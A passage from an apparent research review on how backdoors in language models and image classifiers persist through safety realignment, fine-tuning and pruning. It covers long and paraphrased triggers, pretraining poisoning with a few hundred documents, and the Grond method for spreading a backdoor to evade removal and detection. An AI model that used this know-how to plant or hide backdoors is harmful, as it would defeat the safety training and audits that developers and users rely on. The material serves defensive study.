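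Cao, Cao and Chen explain the result through the model's internal activity. They recorded feed-forward activations for the request alone, the trigger alone, and the two together. With a short trigger, the combined input's activations were closer to the request's than to the trigger's, with cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.72 in layer 15 of the 7B model. With the long sentence, they were closer to the trigger's, with a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.56 for the request's. Realignment changes how the model responds to activity resembling that of harmful requests without a trigger, so it should have less effect when a long trigger dominates the activity.

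By the same algebra as for BadEdit, a training step on a plain request affects a triggered request in proportion to the overlap between their activations. If the activations have equal lengths, the long trigger reduces that overlap by 37%, from 0.89 to 0.56. This reduction seems too small to explain why the success rate after medium realignment is 92% instead of 2%, although differences could accumulate over many layers and steps.

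Results from a fourth model, Vicuna, also support the explanation. With a short trigger, the request dominated Vicuna's activity less than in the other models, with similarities in layer 25 of 0.71 to the request and 0.66 to the trigger. The short-trigger backdoor also lasted longer in Vicuna, with an ASR of 40% after heavy realignment. The explanation works less well for ranking long triggers. In Llama-2-chat 7B, random words and the coherent sentence produced nearly the same similarities, but the sentence did better after medium realignment and worse after heavy realignment.

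The researchers argue that a defender cannot simply train for longer, because heavy realignment reduced general ability by 15%, 25% and 9% in the three models. These percentages compare the final model with the original one, before the attack. Measured from the backdoored model that the defender receives, the losses are about 6%, 18% and 4%, so realignment itself caused a large loss only in the 13B model.

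*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* objects that such long triggers may not look natural. Cao, Cao and Chen accept that the triggers change the text heavily but argue that this does not matter for a chat model, since the attacker wants only a useful answer and can type anything. That argument holds when the attacker uses the model privately, but it is less convincing for a monitored service, where unrelated text around a short request would be easy to notice. An operator might also stop the attack by removing part of that text. Removing half of the trigger's words lowered the ASR from 96.3% to 63.3%, and removing three quarters lowered it to 8.3%.

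### Triggers that vary in wording

Another weakness of a fixed trigger is that defenders who discover it can train the model to ignore it. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed phrase with a different paraphrase for every prompt. The attacker alters only part of the training data for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. The attacker rewrites some prompts and swaps which answer counts as better.

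A language model called the generator produces the paraphrases, and two others try to tell them from ordinary prompts. The stronger one has 7 billion parameters and the weaker one 1.1 billion. In words, the generator's score rewards three things: keeping the original meaning, being recognisable to the stronger model, and escaping the weaker one. If $s$ is the similarity in meaning and $e_S$ and $e_W$ are the errors of the stronger and weaker models, this corresponds to

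$$S=s-\alpha\,e_S+\beta\,e_W$$

(In the printed formula, both error terms have the opposite signs from those the paper describes.) The stronger model's success indicates that a victim model can learn the trigger. The weaker model keeps the trigger from becoming too simple. When Pathmanathan and colleagues left out the weaker model, the generator learned to insert the same string into every prompt.

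Once a backdoor is in place, the generator can produce many alternative triggers for the same prompt. About 40% to 60% of these activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% of paraphrases in a particular style that had not gone through this training.

In the main removal test, the defender knows some triggers, adds them to clean prompts and trains the model to prefer the safe answers. One known trigger is enough to describe a fixed-phrase backdoor, but the backdoor with varying triggers resisted removal much better even when the defender knew 1,000 of them. *AdvBDGen* (2024) states in its longer account that the attacker also used 1,000 triggers. However, it also gives a poisoning rate of 5% for these tests, which would be about 3,750 of the 75,077 training examples, so the defender may have known only about a quarter of the triggers.

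The advantage was smaller when the defender knew no triggers and simply trained the model on examples of harmless behaviour.

| Poisoning rate | Fixed phrase: ASR before → after | Varying wording: ASR before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% → 26% | 29% → 22% |
| 3% | 58% → 37% | 46% → 35% |
| 5% | 64% → 44% | 57% → 47% |

The success rate fell less for the varying triggers, but it had started lower, and the final rates were similar. An answer counts as a success if a scoring model rates it worse than the clean answer by more than a threshold. That threshold is one standard deviation above the average for an unpoisoned model. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of an unpoisoned model's answers would pass it by chance, so the 22% in the first row is weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

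Pathmanathan and colleagues found that varying the trigger's wording made the backdoor no more resistant to latent adversarial training than using a fixed phrase. This defence trains the model to behave safely while its internal activity is perturbed, and it greatly weakened both kinds of backdoor. This is probably because the paraphrases lead to similar activity inside the model despite their different wording, so the defender can disrupt the backdoor there without finding each version of the trigger. Such training can also reduce the model's general performance, and the defender must choose the size of the perturbations carefully.

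## Experiments on the share of poisoned data

Some experiments on image classifiers have found that a backdoor is less persistent when the attacker poisons more of the training data. This is unexpected because the objective $(1-\rho)L_c+\rho L_b$ gives the backdoor loss more weight as the poisoning rate $\rho$ rises, so training should fit the backdoor more firmly. The evidence is hard to interpret because the poisoning rate also affects how well the network learns the backdoor in the first place, and many experiments measure only the combined effect of initial learning and persistence.

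### Fine-tuning at high and low poisoning rates

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The BadNets trigger was a checkerboard patch, and the blended trigger was a cartoon picture. SSBA adds an almost invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The label-consistent attack alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and the poisoning rate cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10.

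The defender had 2% of the training images, about 1,000, and tried plain fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, and linear probing, which retrains only the last layer. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, linear probing cut the ASR of every attack below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower rates, both treatments mostly failed. Over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 89.94% before treatment, 74.36% after plain fine-tuning and about 91% after linear probing.

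### Separate and entangled features

Min and colleagues explain this by examining the input to the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer computes a score $w_c\cdot\phi(x)$ for each class $c$. They plotted the features for the blended attack in two dimensions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together, or entangled.

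Entanglement would certainly defeat linear probing. If a triggered image has the same features as a clean image of the target class, any last layer that linear probing could train gives both images the same scores. A layer that classifies the clean image correctly therefore also assigns the triggered image to the target class.

The explanation is less complete for high poisoning rates. Separate features allow the last layer to treat triggered images differently, but they do not explain why training on clean images alone would make it do so. Weights that affect only triggered images would receive no gradient from clean ones, as in the silent-neuron argument of Liu and colleagues. Presumably the separate cluster still shares many features with clean images, and the large learning rates for linear probing (0.3 to 0.7) let the last layer change substantially.

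These two-dimensional plots can also distort distances, so a direct intervention is better evidence. Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights, which forces the features to change for the network to become accurate again. They then either froze the new layer and trained everything before it, or trained all the weights. The table gives the ASR.

| Attack and poisoning rate | Before | Plain fine-tuning | New last layer, frozen | New last layer, all weights trained |
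| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, 1% | 100% | 99.83% | 3.18% | 16.72% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 99.07% | 7.41% | 79.32% |
| Blended, 1% | 98.12% | 82.36% | 8.50% | 61.23% |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.46% | 75.99% | 6.48% | 49.80% |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.54% | 30.16% | 5.58% | 21.04% |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.20% | 12.69% | 2.50% | 6.69% |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.16% | 94.83% | 64.97% | 89.86% |
| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 99.96% | 22.22% | 96.16% |

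Freezing the new layer worked much better, which supports the idea that the features have to shift. It also lowered clean accuracy from 94.68% to 91.81% on average, because the rest of the network had to adapt to the layer's random weights.

Under plain fine-tuning, less poison did not always make a backdoor more durable. Halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% lowered the final ASR for three of the four attacks. SSBA started with a much lower ASR at 0.5%, but it also kept a smaller share of it (25%, compared with 38% at 1%). The main difference in durability in these experiments is between rates of 10% or more and rates of 5% or less, and durability does not keep rising as the rate falls further.

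### Feature shift tuning

The defence that Min and colleagues built on this explanation, feature shift tuning, also starts with a random last layer. It trains the whole network but adds a term that pushes the new last layer away from the old one:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta,w),y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\qquad\text{subject to }\|w\|_2=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2$$

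Here $\theta$ denotes the weights before the last layer, $w$ the new last layer and $w^{\text{ori}}$ the backdoored one. Because $w$ and $w^{\text{ori}}$ must have the same norm, their inner product depends only on the angle between them. Without that constraint, training could lower the objective indefinitely by increasing the norm of $w$ in the direction opposite to $w^{\text{ori}}$.

The defender would ideally separate the features of triggered images from those of clean ones, but has no triggered images and so uses the old last layer as a substitute. That layer's weights for the target class point toward the features that the backdoor produces. Suppose those weights are (2, 0) and a triggered image has features (5, 1), giving a score of 10. If tuning changes the weights to (0, 2), the score falls to 2. The training data includes clean images of the target class, so the network learns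 to give them features that suit the new weights, but it gets no such training on triggered images. The features of triggered images may still shift along with those of clean images if the two are entangled, which is probably why a new last layer alone often left the backdoor in place.

In the main experiments, at poisoning rates of 5% and below, the method needed only 10 to 15 epochs. The table gives averages over the attacks on each data set. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Swin is a larger network pretrained on ImageNet.

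| Data set and network | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.81% → 0.52% | 94.06% → 93.07% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.13% → 0.41% | 97.40% → 96.17% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin | 87.40% → 0.34% | 85.44% → 80.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin | 95.41% → 0.19% | 85.22% → 79.67% |

With feature shift tuning, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed below 2% overall even when the defender had only 50 clean images. The method also worked at poisoning rates of 10% to 30%. Against BadNets at 5%, the ASR fell to 0.00%, below the chance level of nearly 1%. The method apparently makes the network avoid the target class when the trigger is present, as expected from a term that turns the target class's weights away from the backdoor's features.

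Min and colleagues also tested an attack designed to entangle clean and backdoor features. It poisons 0.3% of the data and adds an equal number of triggered images with their correct labels, so that the trigger alone does not determine the class. Feature shift tuning reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.03% to 1.37%.

On the larger network, the extra term contributed little. Replacing the last layer and training all the weights as usual left an average ASR of 0.38% on CIFAR-100 and 1.90% on Tiny-ImageNet, with slightly higher clean accuracy than feature shift tuning. Both methods lowered accuracy by about 5 points there, a considerable loss when the model may not have a backdoor.

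Xu and colleagues got less favourable results in an independent test, in which they ran the released code with its default settings on CIFAR-10 networks with a poisoning rate of 5%. The ASR of BadNets fell only to 13.10%, and that of the blended attack stayed at 100%, whereas Min and colleagues had reported 3.07% for a blended backdoor at the same rate. Xu and colleagues used random noise instead of a picture as the blended pattern, and trained their backdoored networks at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. They also gave the defender half as many clean images, but this seems unlikely to explain the failure, because 50 images were enough in the original tests.

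### Three different results for BadNets

BadNets shows how much such results depend on the setup. Three groups planted it in a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and applied plain fine-tuning.

| | Min and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| ASR before | 100% | 75.11% | 100% |
| **ASR after** | **99.83%** | **2.98%** | **43.96%** |
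| Clean accuracy before → after | 94.52% → 92.12% | 90.82% → 90.18% | 93.13% → 91.07% |
| Trigger | Checkerboard patch | 3 × 3 square of random colours | 3 × 3 patch |
| Learning rate when planting the backdoor | 0.1 | Probably 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Defender's clean images | 1,000 (2%) | 2,500 (5%) | 500 (1%) |
| Learning rate for fine-tuning | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 | Toolkit default |
| Epochs of fine-tuning | 100 for the versions with a new last layer | 50 | Toolkit default |

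(The toolkit is BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. The figures from Pham and colleagues are for the ordinary backdoor that they compared with Sequential Backdoor Learning.)

The poisoning rate cannot explain the spread, since the highest and lowest results both come from a rate of 1%. The weak start of the backdoor in the middle column does not seem to explain it either. A half-learned backdoor could be easier to remove, but when Pham and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 5%, the backdoor started at 100% and still fell to 1.74%.

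The defender's learning rate can determine whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In other tests by Pham and colleagues, all with 10% poisoned data, lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the final ASR of BadNets on German traffic signs from 3.09% to 93.31%, and that of the blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 8.48% to 58.30%. A different learning rate could therefore explain the 43.96%. It cannot explain the 99.83%, because Min and colleagues used rates of at least 0.01, the rate that removed the backdoor for Pham and colleagues. Their fine-tuning also reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 for Pham and colleagues, so it was not unusually gentle.

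The network's state before fine-tuning is a more promising explanation. If the accuracies in the table also hold for the defenders' images, the middle column's network misclassified about 230 of its 2,500 images, and the first column's misclassified about 55 of 1,000. Fine-tuning therefore had more errors to correct in the middle column and probably moved the weights further. The learning rate used to plant the backdoor may also matter, because it affects both clean accuracy and the kind of minimum training reaches.

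None of these differences explains all three results. Xu and colleagues gave the defender the fewest images, yet their backdoor was more durable than one of the others and less durable than the other. The triggers also differ, and a checkerboard may be easier for a network to recognise than a square of random colours. Finding the cause would require starting from one of these setups and changing one setting at a time.

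### Whether the pattern holds for other attacks

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. Min and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with ordinary SAM, a simplified form of FT-SAM, at three poisoning rates on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

| Attack | 5% poison | 1% poison | 0.5% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 2.99% | 23.72% | 43.04% |
| Striped pattern | 1.96% | 17.27% | 61.93% |
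| Label-consistent | 19.34% | 27.88% | 84.37% |
| Blended | 40.80% | 14.59% | 29.32% |
| SSBA | 2.69% | 2.35% | 1.98% |

The first three backdoors lasted longer when less of the training data was poisoned. Differences in how well the network had learned them cannot explain this trend, because all three started with attack success rates above 92% at every poisoning rate. The blended attack did not show this trend, and the defence worked against SSBA at every rate.

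By contrast, Grond, an attack that spreads a backdoor over many neurons, survived fine-tuning better when more of the data was poisoned. After plain fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 94.28% with 5% poison, 85.52% with 1% and 82.96% with 0.5%. Some of this difference was present before fine-tuning, when the ASRs were 98.04%, 93.51% and 92.91%, but the persistence ratio also fell with less poison, from 96% to 91% and 89%. The fixed-phrase backdoors in the AdvBDGen experiments on language models behaved similarly, keeping 52% of their initial ASR at a poisoning rate of 1% and 69% at 5%.

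The attacker's method can also matter far more than the amount of poison. With Sequential Backdoor Learning and 1% poison, the BadNets backdoor's ASR fell only from 100% to 99.90% after the same fine-tuning that reduced the ordinary backdoor's ASR to 2.98%.

### How much poison a language model needs

For language models, researchers have studied the amount of poison needed to plant a backdoor more thoroughly than the amount needed to make it last. In the largest experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger made a model produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

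The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than the poisoning rate did.

This result also provides some indirect evidence about durability. Because the poisoned documents were scattered at random, the smallest model trained on about 48 million tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next, while the largest trained on about a billion. If clean text quickly erased the effect of each poisoned document, the largest model should have needed many more of them than the smallest. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would hide some forgetting.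 But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text from half to double the usual amount for the two smaller model sizes, and the attack was similarly effective.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even as the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In these runs the poisoned examples were mixed in at random, so new ones appeared throughout training, whereas a user who fine-tunes a finished model on clean data adds none.

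### Clean training after the poison stops

Souly and colleagues tested that situation on a smaller scale, with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on clean and poisoned text. They varied how often a batch contained poisoned text (every step, every second step or every fifth step) and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%).

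Packing more poisoned examples into each batch increased the total number the model needed to learn the backdoor, possibly because it has to train on them in a certain number of separate steps. For instance, a hundred poisoned examples affect a hundred training steps if each is in a different batch, but only two if they are packed into two batches.

For three of these mixtures, Souly and colleagues waited until the ASR was close to 100% and then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depends on when the ASR is measured. The researchers draw no general rule from so few cases about which way of mixing makes a backdoor last longest.

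### Persistence through chat training

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chatbot before releasing it, and this training differs from pretraining much more than further training on clean text does. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimization. The attacker wrote the poisoned documents as conversations without knowing the developer's chat format.

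| Planted behaviour | Poisoning rates tested | Result after chat training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Up to 100% of answers at 0.1%; a clear effect from 0.001% upward |
| Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | 0.1% | Models above 1 billion parameters revealed more of the prompt than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
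| Favouring a product or a false claim | 0.1% | Consistent bias toward the attacker's choice |

The last behaviour has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. After chat training, the gibberish attack worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%.

The third attack may have failed because safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, which works directly against this backdoor, whereas ordinary chat data contain nothing that resembles the gibberish trigger. Or the models may never have learned the behaviour properly. Zhang and colleagues note that their models had only limited pretraining and that the trigger often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. They contrast this with work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data survived safety training.

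These experiments count an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from a clean one after chat training. For most of the attacks, the researchers could not measure a success rate before chat training, because a model that has only completed pretraining does not reliably hold conversations. The results therefore show which attacks still work after chat training, but not how much it weakened each backdoor. The ordinary-string trigger in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lost none of its effect between supervised fine-tuning and the later stages, but that comparison also omits any loss during supervised fine-tuning itself.

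The lowest rate at which the gibberish attack persisted may be the lowest rate at which a model learns it. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of the data is about a million tokens, and the next lower rate, which had no clear effect, is about 100,000. In experiments without chat training, Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor with about 420,000 tokens but failed with about 170,000. To measure how the amount of poison affects durability, researchers would need to start chat training from models that have the same ASR but were trained on different amounts of poison.

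## Tests against many defences at once: durability and stealth

Researchers who propose an attack usually test it against a handful of defences of their own choosing. A user could pick a different defence, or check the model for signs of a backdoor and discard it instead of trying to repair it. An attacker therefore needs stealth as well as durability, and some ways of making a backdoor last might also make it easier to detect.

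Xu and colleagues, whose 2025 comparison supplied several earlier results, distinguish stealth in the input, in the internal features and in the weights. A backdoor is stealthy in the input if people and filters cannot tell a triggered image from a clean one. It is stealthy in the features if the internal features of triggered images mix with those of clean images from the target class. It is stealthy in the weights if no neurons stand out as unusual, so a defender who prunes or retrains suspicious neurons cannot tell which ones to target. Attackers had mostly worked on stealth in the input and the features, but the weights have to store the backdoor whatever the trigger looks like.

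### Twelve attacks against seventeen defences

A comparison presented at the 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) covers twelve earlier attacks and seventeen defences. The researchers tested all twelve attacks against the nine defences that try to remove a backdoor, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. They used the other eight, which only detect backdoors or poisoned data, mainly on their own attack, Grond.

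The main test used ResNet-18 networks, CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows Grond and eight of the earlier attacks. The last column gives the lowest ASR that any of the nine removal methods achieved.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Visible patch | 100% | 33.90% | 29.81% | 1.06% |
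| Blend | Visible noise over the whole image | 100% | 39.71% | 62.04% | 0.33% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 99.37% | 2.59% | 1.55% | 0.04% |
| Bpp | Slightly coarser colours | 99.93% | 7.39% | 8.08% | 1.00% |
| Adap-blend | Blended picture, trained to mix with clean features | 99.67% | 66.10% | 33.34% | 1.19% |
| SSDT | Varies, and works only on chosen classes | 90.30% | 1.47% | 1.20% | 0.20% |
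| AdvDoor | Faint optimised pattern | 100% | 44.56% | 57.38% | 1.23% |
| Narcissus | Faint optimised pattern, labels unchanged | 99.64% | 84.53% | 64.19% | 23.98% |
| Grond | Faint optimised pattern, labels unchanged | 98.04% | 91.71% | 93.44% | 80.07% |

Xu and colleagues count an attack as having failed against a defence if its ASR ends below 60%. By that standard, all twelve earlier attacks failed against FT-SAM, a defence that changes the weights by fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization. None ended with an ASR above 24%.

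The averages hide large differences between defences. Blend's 62.04% combines three results of 99% or more with two below 9%, so whether this attack survives depends almost entirely on which defence the user picks. The user cannot compare the purified networks' ASR afterwards, because measuring it requires the trigger. They can only rely on published comparisons, and this one would have led them to choose FT-SAM.

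That advice does not hold for larger images. On 200 ImageNet classes, the researchers tested eight of the earlier attacks against three defences, and AdvDoor survived all three. Its ASR was 98.90% after FT-SAM, 61.31% after I-BAU and 100% after pruning unusually sensitive channels. The researchers ran FT-SAM for only 25 epochs because its default schedule lowered clean accuracy to 46.5%.

### Neurons that reveal the backdoor

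The gap between WaNet and Blend looks surprising, because WaNet's designers had put more effort into hiding the trigger. To explain it, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger (a neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer). If $f_k(x)$ is the output of neuron $k$ on a clean image $x$ and $G(x)$ is the same image with the trigger, the measure is

$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\big\|f_k(x)-f_k(G(x))\big\|_2$$

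In networks with the earlier backdoors, a few neurons scored far higher than the rest. For each of ten of these backdoors, the researchers found a score cutoff above which deleting neurons removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A real defender cannot calculate this score without the trigger, so FT-SAM targets large weights instead, and some pruning methods target neurons that strongly amplify small changes in their input.

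Xu and colleagues suspect that a faint trigger makes the problem worse because the network has to amplify it more. Suppose a later layer needs a signal of 5 to switch its answer to the target class. A trigger that changes a neuron's input by 1 needs fivefold amplification, while one that changes it by 0.1 needs fiftyfold. The large weights required for fiftyfold amplification make the neuron easy to find.

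Faintness cannot be the whole explanation, however, because AdvDoor and Narcissus also use faint triggers, yet on average they outlasted BadNets' visible patch under both pruning and fine-tuning. Their triggers are optimised to push images toward the target class, so they probably resemble features that the network already uses to recognise that class and need less amplification. WaNet's warping is unrelated to those features. This explanation fits the results for Discover-and-Relabel, whose triggers also overlap with features of clean images.

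### How Grond spreads the backdoor

Grond combines a trigger of this kind with a training procedure that keeps individual neurons from standing out. The attacker first trains a separate network, the surrogate, on clean data. It then searches for one pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate assign as many images as possible to the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big)\big]$$

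With $\epsilon=8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no colour value changes by more than about 3% of that range. The attacker adds the pattern only to training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5% means 2,500 images, half of the target class.

The second component is called Adversarial Backdoor Injection. After every epoch, the attacker calculates for each neuron an upper bound $\sigma$ on how much it can amplify a change in its input. If a neuron's bound is far above average for its layer, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's mean:

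$$\theta_k\leftarrow\operatorname{mean}(\theta)\quad\text{if}\quad \sigma(\theta_k)>\operatorname{mean}(\sigma)+3\,\operatorname{std}(\sigma)$$

For instance, if the bounds in a layer average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the limit is 3.2. A neuron with a bound of 4 loses its weights, and one with a bound of 3 keeps them. Training then has to rebuild the lost part of the backdoor, and whenever it concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons again, the next round removes them. Over 200 epochs, the backdoor spreads across many neurons that each contribute a little. (Setting the weights to zero instead would be simpler, but then training did not converge.)

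At a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond's average ASR was 93.44% after the fine-tuning defences and 91.71% after pruning. Its clean accuracy was 93.43% before any defence. One of the pruning methods relies on the same bound as Grond's training, so Grond was in effect trained against it, and the results against the other defences are better evidence. FT-SAM changed a few neurons in a BadNets network much more than the others, but its changes to the Grond network were smaller and showed no such peaks.

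An ablation tested the effect of the spreading by leaving out the injection step. In an InceptionNeXt network on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the attack success rate from 96.81% to 2.37% for a backdoor with the same type of trigger but no injection step. With the injection step, the rate after FT-SAM was 92.02%.

This result also suggests that Grond's success does not come from its trigger pattern alone. A pattern optimised to mislead one network can often mislead others that contain no backdoor, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often Grond's trigger fools a clean network. But if the pattern alone were responsible, it should also have fooled the InceptionNeXt network that FT-SAM had purified. On the 200 ImageNet classes, however, the trigger itself may explain much of Grond's durability. AdvDoor, given the same trigger and target class as Grond but no injection step, survived FT-SAM and pruning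 slightly better. Grond was clearly ahead only against I-BAU, at 87.75% compared with 61.31%.

### Grond's requirements and limits

Grond requires control of training, so it suits attackers who supply finished models. Xu and colleagues tried to achieve a similar effect by altering only the data. They added the trigger to a few images from other classes and kept those images' correct labels, so that the network would not learn the trigger too strongly. The best version's ASR was 90.78% at release but fell to 5.84% after pruning.

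The results also depend on the network. The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for three other architectures, with the trigger computed on a ResNet-18 or on the attacked architecture.

| Attacked network | Surrogate | FT-SAM | I-BAU | Feature shift tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 78.42% | 14.53% | 92.68% |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 95.14% | 76.51% | 90.58% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-18 | 23.88% | 48.14% | 88.94% |
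| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 16.91% | 54.76% | 71.29% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 2.17% | 91.67% | 3.82% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 90.14% | 97.21% | 97.29% |

An attacker who trains the model knows its architecture and can use a matching surrogate, so the poor results with a ResNet-18 surrogate are avoidable. The failure on DenseNet121 is more serious, because FT-SAM and I-BAU defeated Grond with either surrogate. On a fifth architecture, EfficientNet-B0, the attack success rate stayed at 68% or higher in every test.

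On transformers with 85 to 304 million weights, the ASR stayed above 85% after plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and feature shift tuning. For these networks, the researchers doubled the trigger strength and applied the injection step to attention heads. The transformers reached only 79% to 83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 before defence, well below the ResNet-18, so they are not typical of models a user would want to keep.

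Changing the labels of poisoned images made Grond more effective at release but less reliable afterwards. With 5% of the data poisoned, this version's attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% after FT-SAM. With 0.5% poisoned, it was still 99.04% after FT-SAM. As in the experiments on poisoning rates, the backdoor was more durable with less poison, though this was not true of the version with unchanged labels.

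Xu and colleagues also ran two adaptive tests, in which the defender knows how Grond works. In the first, the defender had the trigger and pruned the neurons that responded to it most strongly. This lowered clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor neurons were no longer separable from useful ones. In the second, the defender added random noise to the weights of the normalisation layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, while the ASR rose slightly to 99.74%.

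Neither of these tests retrains the network, so they are narrower than they sound. The researchers did not try the obvious use of a known trigger, which is to add it to images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the network on them. Their closest experiment is adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it. This lowered Grond's ASR from 98.04% to 89.69% on ResNet-18 and from 81.07% to 64.30% on DenseNet121, although the paper describes it as having no effect. On ResNet-18, accuracy on newly generated misleading images rose from 3.82% to 62.24%. The network had learned to resist most such changes but still responded to the trigger, which is further evidence that Grond plants a real backdoor.

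### Whether durability costs stealth

Grond was also hard to detect. The researchers trained 20 networks at each of three poisoning rates and applied five methods for recognising backdoored models. None identified more than 5 of the 20 networks at any poisoning rate. An input filter called IBD-PSC caught every BadNets trigger, but with Grond it caught none and wrongly flagged 10.33% of clean images.

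A method that screens training data did better at the highest poisoning rate, 5%, where it found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250. Screening is little help to someone who downloads a finished model and never sees the data.

P-Trojan, the language-model attack that aligns its trigger with the clean task, did much worse in its only reported detection test. Cui and colleagues ran BadActs, which examines a model's internal activity to detect backdoors, on their backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B. BadActs flagged 99% of prompts containing the ten-token trigger and 10% of clean prompts.

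Cui and colleagues argue that so many false alarms limit the detector's practical value, and they are right about automatic blocking. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, 100,000 prompts will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. The detector is more useful to an operator who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. P-Trojan uses the same string every time, so that string would recur among the flagged prompts and the operator could test it directly.

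Grond and P-Trojan cannot be compared directly because they were tested on different kinds of models and against different kinds of detectors. Cui and colleagues also report no detection rate for an ordinary trigger in the same model, so it is unclear whether gradient alignment made P-Trojan easier to detect.

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that a backdoor can be both durable and stealthy. In the weights, the two goals largely coincide, because a backdoor spread over many neurons is harder to find and to remove. In the input, faint triggers did badly when they were unrelated to the target class, but Grond's trigger is faint and lasted longest. Grond's drawbacks are that the attacker must control training and that its results vary across architectures.

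Durability and stealth may conflict more sharply in language models. Cao, Cao and Chen's long triggers seem to last because they dominate the model's internal activity, which should also make them easier for a detector such as BadActs to recognise. This is a conjecture, because none of the studies described here tested language-model attacks against defences on the scale of the CCS comparison.

### Residual backdoors in purified models

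A low ASR after purification can make defenders overconfident. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the backdoor remained in purified image classifiers by retraining them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which were poisoned. The number of poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

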